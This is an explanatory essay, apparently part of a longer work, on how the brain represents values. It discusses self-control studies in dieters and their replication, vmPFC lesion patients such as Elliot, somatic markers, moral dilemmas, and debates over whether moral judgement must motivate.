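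*Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain and pain-related brain* describes a later experiment with painful heat. Activity in the striatum again followed what the researchers had told people, but the results for the vmPFC and OFC were less consistent. *How instructed knowledge modulates the neural systems of reward learning* (2011), which studied rewards, reports that knowing the odds in advance improved people's choices and weakened the learning-related response to feedback in the nucleus accumbens. The paper concludes that people use the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, to adjust how valuation regions respond to outcomes, depending on how useful the feedback is.

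These results fit easily with the view that values rest on reward. The announcement moved an expectation from one image to the other, but it didn't make shocks any better or worse. In the prediction-error formula, it changed V but not r. The odour labels are harder to reconcile with this view, because they changed how good or bad the outcome itself seemed.

A belief about one reward can also affect the response to another. In *Belief about Nicotine Modulates Subjective Craving and Insula Activity in Deprived Smokers*, smokers who had gone without cigarettes smoked one with or without nicotine, and the researchers sometimes misinformed them about which. In a learning task involving market values, insula activity followed those values only when the smokers believed their cigarette had contained nicotine. The cigarette's actual nicotine content made no significant difference.

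### The worth of something new

Most people have never tasted tea-flavoured jelly, so they haven't learned a value for it, but they can still decide whether they want some. Rangel and Hare, in *Neural computations associated with goal-directed choice*, propose that people learn the values of basic attributes and then combine them. Suppose a diner values each unit of sweetness at 3 points, bitterness at −2 and wobbliness at −1. A tea jelly with two units of sweetness, one of bitterness and two of wobbliness is worth 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, so the diner might try it. People also have much less to learn this way, because twenty values, one for each of ten flavours and ten textures, are enough to judge all hundred combinations.

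Pessiglione and Daunizeau describe a simple network that could do this in the OFC. Cells in the first layer respond to features of whatever the person is considering, and cells in the second layer combine those features. Another part of the brain can then calculate the value as a weighted sum of the second layer's activity. They argue that some region has to construct value in this way because the brain can't detect it in the world as it detects colour and speed.

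Their model also addresses one of Hayden and Niv's objections, that many OFC cells don't respond to value or fire less as it rises. In the simulations, the network's overall activity could increase slightly with value, as it usually does in brain scans, even though only about half of its cells became more active. In one set of recordings from monkeys, the figure was 53.8%. A region could therefore calculate value even if its individual cells respond in mixed ways. These mixed responses don't show that the OFC works like this network, since other arrangements could produce them too.

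In 2013, Helen Barron and colleagues tested how people judge new foods. *To What Extent Memory Could Contribute to Impaired Food Valuation and Choices*, a review, describes how volunteers chose between foods such as tea jelly and pea mousse, each made from two familiar ingredients that they had never tasted together. To choose, they had to remember the ingredients, imagine the combination and judge it. The brain's response to something usually weakens with repetition, and Barron's team used this to work out which memories were active. They concluded that memories of both ingredients were active together in the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex.

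Adding up the values of an option's attributes doesn't always give the value of the whole. Many people like custard and like mustard but wouldn't eat them together. A network can represent such preferences if some of its cells respond to combinations, though a person may need to imagine eating the two together before those cells respond.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau would allow features to be anything a person can represent, including tastes, how long a reward will take to arrive, or an imagined holiday in Paris. If dishonesty can be a feature too, a man could feel reluctant to join a tax scheme he has only just heard of. The network would explain how his dislike of dishonesty spreads to a new case, but not how he recognises that the scheme is dishonest, which may take time and expert help, or why dishonesty has a negative weight for him.

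### Reinterpreting an event

In the odour experiment the researchers supplied the label, but people can also relabel events themselves. A woman whose friend hasn't answered her message feels snubbed until she reminds herself that the friend is working nights. Psychologists call this reappraisal. People use it deliberately, for instance when they tell themselves before an exam that a racing heart shows they are ready.

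*A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* argues from the odour results that thought can reach far into sensory processing in the brain and change how pleasantness is represented there. If so, reappraisal could change the feeling itself and not just how a person talks about it. Imaging studies have often found more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, and less in the amygdala, while people reinterpret upsetting pictures. The amygdala may respond when a person decides that something upsetting has a harmless explanation, but not when they hear that a shock is now unlikely. That would reconcile these findings with the shock experiment, in which the announcements did not affect the amygdala.

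Reappraisal depends on what a person can believe. The woman can't comfort herself by attributing her friend's silence to a night shift if she knows her friend has the week off. She also has to know what a night shift is and how it would explain the silence, so her feelings depend on a fairly detailed understanding of her friend's life.

### Dieters and the lateral prefrontal cortex

Dieting puts pleasure in conflict with a longer-term aim, which makes it convenient for studying self-control. For *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned 37 dieters while they rated 50 foods separately for taste and health. For each dieter, the researchers then picked a food that the dieter had rated neutral on both, and the dieter chose between it and each of the other foods. The dieters had a reason to choose honestly because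 they had to eat one of their choices afterwards.

Nineteen of the dieters counted as self-controllers because they took health into account and turned down most foods that were tasty but unhealthy. The other eighteen chose by taste alone. In both groups, vmPFC activity followed how much a dieter wanted to eat the food. It reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the others.

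We can describe the difference as one of weights:

value = (taste weight × taste) + (health weight × health)

Suppose a doughnut scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, and taste has a weight of 1. If health has a weight of 0.2, the doughnut is worth 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, and the dieter eats it. If health has a weight of 1.5, the doughnut is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and the dieter doesn't eat it.

Hare and colleagues proposed that the DLPFC changes the weights. It was more active when dieters resisted temptation than when they gave in, and more active in the self-controllers than in the others. Its activity didn't follow the health ratings, so it apparently wasn't producing a competing value. They found no direct sign that the DLPFC suppressed the vmPFC, but it may influence it indirectly. When self-controllers considered unhealthy food, more activity in the DLPFC went with less in the neighbouring inferior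 frontal gyrus, whose activity rose and fell with that of the vmPFC. Rangel and Hare note that magnetic stimulation over the inferior frontal gyrus has changed people's purchases, gambles and social decisions. This is better evidence than the scans that the region influences choices, but it doesn't show that the region does so by adjusting the vmPFC.

The study became very influential, but nobody repeated it directly for more than ten years. Scholz, Chan and colleagues did so in *Can we have a second helping?* (2022), with 80 people in the Netherlands and a plan published in advance. The vmPFC results mostly replicated. Its activity again followed how much people wanted the food, whether or not they were good at self-control. It reflected how healthy the food was only in the self-controllers, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.093), and the 2009 paper had not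 reported that comparison.

The finding about the DLPFC replicated much less well. Self-controllers showed no extra activity there when they resisted temptation, and if anything showed less. When Scholz and colleagues averaged activity over the whole region, they found no difference between resisting and giving in. They seemed to reproduce the original result only when they picked, for each person, the point in the region where that difference was largest. This method can produce an effect by chance, just as a hundred fair coins tossed ten times each will include one that looks biased. They got the same result when they ran the analysis on white matter, the brain's wiring, where no such difference should appear.

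The researchers found no evidence for the indirect route among the self-controllers, but they did find evidence for it when they included all 59 people who had shown any self-control. They also found a direct link that suggested suppression of the vmPFC, and another link in the opposite direction.

Only 15 of the 80 people counted as self-controllers, even under a looser definition than the original, so the replication could have missed a modest effect. Chen, He and colleagues (2018), in *Increased BOLD Signals in dlPFC Is Associated With Stronger Self-Control*, had linked DLPFC activity to better control over food choices in 41 young women. Still, after the replication, it is hard to treat the DLPFC's role in resisting temptation as established. Scholz and colleagues suggest that people who are good at self-control may find the doughnut less tempting to begin with.

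### Whether reward drives self-control

A reward theorist can say that the dieter who refuses the doughnut is still following rewards. She wants to fit into last summer's clothes, hopes her doctor will be pleased, and would feel guilty after eating it. Scholz and colleagues think their results fit a theory of this kind, in which self-control is an ordinary choice. Short-term and long-term considerations are weighed together, without a special system to protect either. O'Reilly, who traces goals back to biological needs, would add that the goal of dieting must have come from something rewarding.

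This is a persuasive account of motivation. A dieter who expected nothing good from being healthy, and nothing bad from being ill, would have no reason to refuse unhealthy food. Knowing which foods are healthy is not enough. In the replication, the two groups agreed almost perfectly about this (the correlation between their average ratings was 0.989), yet most people ate the unhealthy foods they liked. Their knowledge of what was healthy had less influence on their choices than it did for the self-controllers.

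Past rewards may explain why the dieter cares about her health, but she still needs to understand what her health requires, and she can't learn that from them. She can't tell from the taste of a doughnut what it will do to her arteries in thirty years. She can feel guilty about eating it only because she has a concept of health and believes that doughnuts are bad for it.

People can also control their impulses to satisfy an urge that doesn't reflect their real values. A patient who gambles because of a dopamine drug may sit calmly at the roulette table for hours, push thoughts of his family out of his mind and tell himself that each loss brings the next win closer. He is controlling his feelings and reinterpreting events with some skill so that he can keep gambling, yet he will be glad to lose the urge when his doctor changes the prescription.

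## Brain damage that separates knowing from caring

Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) can explain what would be right or sensible, but no longer seem to care about it as they once did. Their problem is almost the opposite of that of the gambler on a dopamine drug, who has an urge he doesn't think is worth following. If values are feelings, people with this damage should have lost many of their values, but not if values are judgements.

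### A man who knew what to do

The best-known case is a patient called EVR in the medical literature and Elliot in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994). He was a successful professional with a happy marriage until he developed a tumour at the base of his frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but he was left with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Afterwards he went bankrupt in reckless business ventures and divorced twice. He could also drift away from a task and spend hours on something irrelevant.

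Elliot's intelligence was still average or better on every subtest, and he passed the tests that usually reveal frontal damage. Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver then gave him five tests of social knowledge, and the two researchers published the results in 1991. In one test, Elliot had to suggest how a person who had broken a spouse's flowerpot could keep the spouse from getting angry. In another, he described what might happen after a bank teller gave someone too much money, and he mentioned the consequences more often than healthy people did. In the last, he had to say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why. His reasons put him between the fourth and fifth of five stages of moral reasoning. Damasio reports that only about 11% of middle-class American men have reached the fifth stage by age 36.

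But his feelings had changed. He described the ruin of his life so calmly that Damasio found the story more upsetting than he did. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, he said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did. At the end of one session, after thinking of plenty of good solutions to a problem, he said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

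In most of Saver's tests, Elliot only had to list or predict things, not choose. His scores show that he had the knowledge, but not that he could use it in a changing situation with another person reacting to him. Some patients, however, lack less verbal kinds of social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) reports that 20 people with damage involving this region were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting non-verbal expressions of emotion. Someone who cares about a friend may still do nothing to help if they can't see that the friend is hurt.

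### Somatic markers

Damasio explains cases like Elliot's with the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis. When someone considers an option, the brain partly recreates the bodily state, such as a tight stomach, that came with similar outcomes in the past. This marks the option as good or bad before the person has worked out its downsides, and leaves fewer options to reason about. Without these markers, Elliot could list options indefinitely because none felt better than the rest. Damasio thinks feelings help people decide, but unlike Shenhav, he doesn't claim that they are the only values that drive deliberate action.

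Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game. In two of the four decks, each card paid $100, but penalties totaled $1,250 for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. In the other two, each card paid $50 and penalties totaled $250 for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing one. Patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing the losing decks and didn't sweat beforehand.

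Critics have offered other explanations. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players throughout the game and reported in 2004 that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. The sweating might therefore result from knowing which decks are bad rather than guide the choice. The bad decks also begin with a run of gains, so players have to give up an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came sooner, patients with vmPFC damage did about as well as healthy people. Perhaps the patients can learn that a deck is bad but have trouble changing their minds about one that started well.

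Damasio also allows that the brain can simulate a bodily state without producing it. This makes his hypothesis more plausible, since people don't blush or sweat over every decision, but also harder to test. If a patient makes good choices without any measurable bodily response, a defender can say that the brain simulated the marker.

Not everyone with this kind of damage manages as badly as Elliot. PsyPost's *Study suggests that prefrontal cortex damage can have a paradoxical effect* (2021) describes a patient, MJ, whose decisions in the laboratory were less biased than other people's. He kept a demanding job, though he had some trouble with social situations and everyday judgement. Sanjay Manohar, one of the researchers, notes that the damage is slightly different in each patient. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes the region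 as critical for various aspects of cognition and behaviour as well as emotion, so a patient who seems not to care may have lost something else too.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

If feelings contribute to moral judgement itself, losing them should change what people judge acceptable. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested this in six patients who had suffered vmPFC damage on both sides as adults. A psychologist used interviews and reports from relatives to rate how much empathy, embarrassment and guilt each patient showed in daily life, and five of the six received the worst possible rating for all three. The patients' IQs ranged from 84 to 143.

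The patients answered questions about 50 imaginary situations, as did twelve healthy people and twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain. The researchers called a situation "personal" if it involved directly harming someone, and "high-conflict" if the people in the comparison groups disagreed about it.

| Type of situation | Example | Patients' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | Much like other people's |
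| Personal, low conflict | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | Always no |
| Personal, high conflict | Smothering a baby to save several people | Yes more often than other people |

In all thirteen high-conflict situations, the patients were more willing to do the harm than either comparison group. The odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times those for a healthy person. For instance, if healthy people said yes to a question 40% of the time, patients would say yes about 76% of the time.

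Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they could still state, such as not harming people and saving as many lives as possible. In the low-conflict cases, both rules give the same answer, since abandoning the baby hurts it and saves nobody. In the high-conflict cases, the rules conflict, and most people's horror at smothering a baby helps them decide. A separate group of healthy people rated the low-conflict cases just as emotional, so the patients did not answer those normally just because the examples were milder.

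Philosophers call it "utilitarian" to choose whatever produces the most welfare overall, but the patients may have chosen this way because the killing troubled them less, not because they cared more about the lives they could save. They were not calm and calculating in every situation, either. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than healthy people did, even though this cost them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. Such patients can evidently still react emotionally to an insult to themselves while feeling little for someone else.

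The questions also had the form "Would you … in order to …?" A patient who said yes might have been predicting what he would do without thinking it right, but the researchers treat the answers as moral judgements.

A later experiment tested judgments of blame more directly. Suppose a woman puts what she believes is poison into a colleague's coffee, but it is actually sugar. Most people condemn her because she meant to kill. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* that patients with vmPFC damage judged such attempts mainly by their harmless outcome. HCPLive's *Moral judgment and frontotemporal networks* reports the same tendency in people with other frontal injuries or frontotemporal dementia.

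Lesion research from 2025 provides similar evidence. When a manager pursues a profitable plan knowing it will harm the environment, people usually say the harm was intentional, but when the plan happens to help the environment, they usually say the help was not. Patients with vmPFC damage judged the harm and the help to be similarly intentional. One explanation is that healthy people's disapproval of the harm affects how they describe the manager's intentions, and that the patients disapprove less strongly.

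### Damage in childhood

Elliot had a working vmPFC for decades before his operation, so he could have learned his principles with the help of feeling and kept them without it. To find out whether people need feeling to acquire values, researchers have studied patients whose vmPFC was damaged much earlier in life.

Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999, *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*) studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. One had surgery for a tumour at three months. He recovered well and developed normally at first, but by the age of nine he had little motivation and limited contact with other people. Like Elliot, both patients had normal basic cognitive abilities but gave little thought to the future consequences of their decisions. Unlike him, they also did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning. They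 seemed never to have learned some of the rules that Elliot knew but could not follow.

Damasio describes a case that S. S. Ackerly and A. L. Benton reported in 1948, of a man with severe frontal brain damage from around the time of birth. He was usually polite and knew a lot about makes of car, but he could never keep a job. He would lose interest after a few days, and he sometimes stole. Neither reward nor punishment seemed to affect his behaviour. If people acquire values by learning from rewards, as Sotala proposes, we would expect someone who can't learn from rewards to behave roughly like this.

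Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared early and late damage in more patients in 2014. They described simple situations in which someone could benefit by breaking a moral rule or hurting another person. Patients whose vmPFC damage occurred in childhood or adolescence approved of these selfish acts more often than other people did. Patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected them, as healthy people do. People with psychopathy answered much like the early-damage group. However, the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the typical psychopath doesn't have the same brain damage.

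This is good evidence that people need the vmPFC more to acquire concern for others than to keep judging selfish acts wrong. The finding is somewhat surprising, because young brains often compensate for injury better than older ones. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review, cites two studies in which earlier damage led to milder cognitive problems but worse social and moral reasoning.

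It is less clear that a lack of feeling caused the problem. A child with this damage may feel guilty after hitting a friend but not connect the guilt with what she did, or may forget the connection by the next day. If she steals and loses her temper, she may also have fewer friends, and so fewer chances to learn what friendship requires. Few people have early damage confined to this region, so researchers can't easily separate these explanations.

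### Where the brain keeps the idea of generosity

Elliot kept his moral concepts, so the obvious comparison is with someone who has lost them. In *The Neural Basis of Human Social Values*, Zahn, Moll and colleagues (2008) looked for where the brain represents such concepts by scanning 29 people as they read sentences about themselves and their best friend. For example, a participant named Tom whose best friend was Sam might read that Tom acts stingily towards Sam, or that Sam acts generously towards Tom. Participants rated how pleasant each action would feel, and after the scan they chose a word for the feeling.

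| | In line with the value | Against the value |
|---|---|---|
| The participant acts | Pride | Guilt |
| The friend acts | Gratitude | Indignation or anger |

The table shows the most common feeling in each case. In earlier work, the researchers had measured how much detail each concept gives about a person's behaviour. In all four cases, the upper part of the right anterior temporal lobe was more active for concepts that gave more detail, whether the behaviour was good or bad and whoever was responsible for it.

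Activity in the frontal lobes and the reward system depended on the feeling. An area at the front of the vmPFC was more active for pride and guilt, while the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) was more active for indignation. Pride was also associated with activity in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine. People who felt guilty more often had more activity in the subgenual cingulate, a region towards the back of the vmPFC (correlation 0.66).

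Zahn and colleagues conclude that a social value combines a stable concept with feelings that change with the situation, as Moll's model predicts. This would explain how a man can have one idea of generosity but feel proud of his own and grateful for his friend's. The findings are also a problem for any theory that simply attaches a good or bad feeling to each concept. Guilt and indignation are both unpleasant, yet they involved different brain regions, and the researchers found no region that responded to all the unpleasant feelings more than to the pleasant ones. However, these are correlations in people imagining what a friend might do, so they don't show that either the concept or the feelings are necessary for a value.

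Lesion research from 2025 partly tests this for the subgenual cingulate. Damage there and in a neighbouring part of the cingulate specifically impaired people's ability to learn which actions brought rewards to someone else. This fits the link with guilt, which also involves concern about how one's actions affect another person.

The anterior temporal lobe responds to concepts of every kind rather than specialising in social values. In *Mapping the Multiple Graded Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Lobe Representational Hub*, Binney, Hoffman and Lambon Ralph (2016) repeated an experiment by Zahn's group, using a method that gives a clearer signal from the underside of the lobe. The upper part again responded more to social concepts, such as "tactless", than to others, but an area lower down responded much more strongly, and about equally to all concepts. In *Social semantics*, Pexman,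 Diveica and Binney (2023) discuss the possibility that the whole lobe is one system for knowledge, whose upper part has closer links to regions involved in emotion. On this view, people understand "generous" in much the same way as "edition", except that emotion also contributes somewhat.

### When the concepts go

Frontotemporal degeneration gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. In one form, semantic dementia, people lose the meanings of words and objects. In another, the first sign is usually a change in behaviour. Both forms can make people behave badly towards others.

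Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, tested what such patients still know. In a test of concepts, 19 patients had to say, for example, whether "adventurous" is closer to "courage" or to "controlled". In another test, on long-term consequences, they had to say, for example, whether ignoring your employer's requests is more likely to lower your standard of living or to lead someone to violently attack you. On average, the patients scored 66% for concepts and 75% for long-term consequences, while healthy people scored 90% and 87%.

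Zahn and colleagues looked for a double dissociation, with some patients worse at concepts and others worse at consequences. They compared each patient's two scores with the pattern in healthy people, and counted a difference only if its probability of arising by chance was below 0.0026 (0.05 divided by the 19 patients). Six patients were worse at concepts than at long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse.

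This is a double dissociation, but the evidence for half of it comes from one man. Brain scans of 15 of the patients give the dissociation some support. Those who had lost more tissue at the very front of the frontal lobes than in the right anterior temporal lobe tended to do worse on consequences than on concepts. The difference in tissue loss accounted for about 30% of the variation in the difference between their scores.

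Both tests measured knowledge, though, so they distinguish two kinds of knowing rather than knowing from caring. Showing that knowing and caring are separate would require one group of patients who know but don't care and another who care but don't know.

| Patients | Moral concepts | Moral feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with vmPFC damage | Mostly kept | Reduced |
| Patients with anterior temporal degeneration | Reduced | Would have to be normal |

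The evidence supports only half of a double dissociation between knowing and caring. It shows that brain damage can reduce caring and spare knowledge, but not that people can lose the knowledge and still care. Zahn and colleagues didn't measure whether their patients still cared. Semantic dementia often damages the back of the OFC too, so patients who have lost the concept of kindness may also have lost some of the feeling. The children with hydranencephaly whom Merker described seem to have feelings without concepts, but they never had the concepts, so their cases can't show what survives when a person loses them.

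The missing patient might be a grandfather with semantic dementia who no longer understands the word "generous" but beams whenever he shares his sweets. He would still care about giving, but he couldn't apply that care to new cases as someone who endorses generosity would. If his grandson asked whether it would be generous to pay a friend's rent, he couldn't tell, and he couldn't disapprove of a stingy employer unless he saw someone being hurt.

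In 2017, Zahn and colleagues argued that people with frontotemporal degeneration often behave badly because they no longer know what is appropriate, not because they can't control themselves. Elliot, however, did well when Saver tested his knowledge of consequences. Zahn's team suggests that this test relied on short-term consequences or familiar rules. Most people know that it is wrong to run a red light, for example, but they have to think further ahead to say what might happen if they do it at two in the morning.

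Even so, ignorance of consequences doesn't explain every case. Zahn and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which all 16 patients with the behavioural form of the disease could describe what their actions might lead to, but 12 said they were not very concerned.

### Whether a judgement has to move anyone

The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks that patients like Elliot refute motivational internalism, a popular theory of moral judgement. According to this theory, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. In *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003), Roskies argues that people with vmPFC damage make ordinary moral judgements without this motivation.

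Roskies's evidence that the patients make moral judgements is that they reason and talk about morality much as other people do, and that they learned the meanings of moral words before the injury. Her evidence that they lack motivation comes partly from their behaviour and partly from tests of how their skin responds to emotional pictures. Most people sweat slightly when they see these pictures, but the patients often don't. Internalists could weaken their claim to say only that moral judgements normally motivate people, or that they motivate rational people. Roskies thinks this would make the theory either trivial or too weak to tell us much about moral judgement.

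One reply is that the patients' judgements are not genuine. R. M. Hare suggested that people who use words like "ought" without being moved may only be reporting what others call right, as a colour-blind man can learn to say that ripe tomatoes are red. This seems plausible for someone whose brain damage dates from infancy. It seems less plausible for Elliot, whose damage came in adulthood, after he had learned what "ought" means, just as someone who loses colour vision at forty still knows what "red" means.

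Michael Cholbi defends a different version of this reply. He argues that we decide what people believe by making sense of everything they say and do. If a man says that he must keep his promises but breaks them without regret, we have reason to doubt that he believes it. Roskies answered that the patients formed their moral beliefs before the injury, and that the damage spares the regions needed to keep them. The results on dilemmas and attempted harm complicate her answer because they suggest that the patients' judgements are not entirely normal. But the patients still rejected abandoning a baby for their own convenience, as almost everyone else did, and nothing in their answers suggests that they misunderstood the question.

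Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine, in a 2008 reply, doubt instead that the motivation is missing. The skin responses are weak evidence that it is. In the original experiment, the patients failed to respond when they only looked at the pictures, but mostly responded normally when asked to describe what they saw. Sweating at a picture of a disaster also differs from being motivated to keep a promise.

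The patients' behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Elliot mainly harmed himself, through bad investments and wasted time, which looks more like poor judgement than indifference to right and wrong. Some patients seem to want things that they can't bring themselves to pursue. Damasio describes a New York stockbroker who lost much of his frontal lobes in a tumour operation. He kept making plans to return to work but never carried out even the simplest of them. A patient's moral motivation could likewise fail to produce action, and most internalists require only that some motivation be present.

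It would help to see what patients do when something real is at stake. Elliot could explain what might happen to someone who keeps a bank's mistaken overpayment, but Saver's test didn't show what he would do with the money. If he said he ought to return it and then kept it without hesitation or unease, Roskies would have a much better example. If he returned it straight away while feeling nothing, internalists could say his judgement had motivated him, and anyone who thinks values are feelings would have to explain why he returned it.
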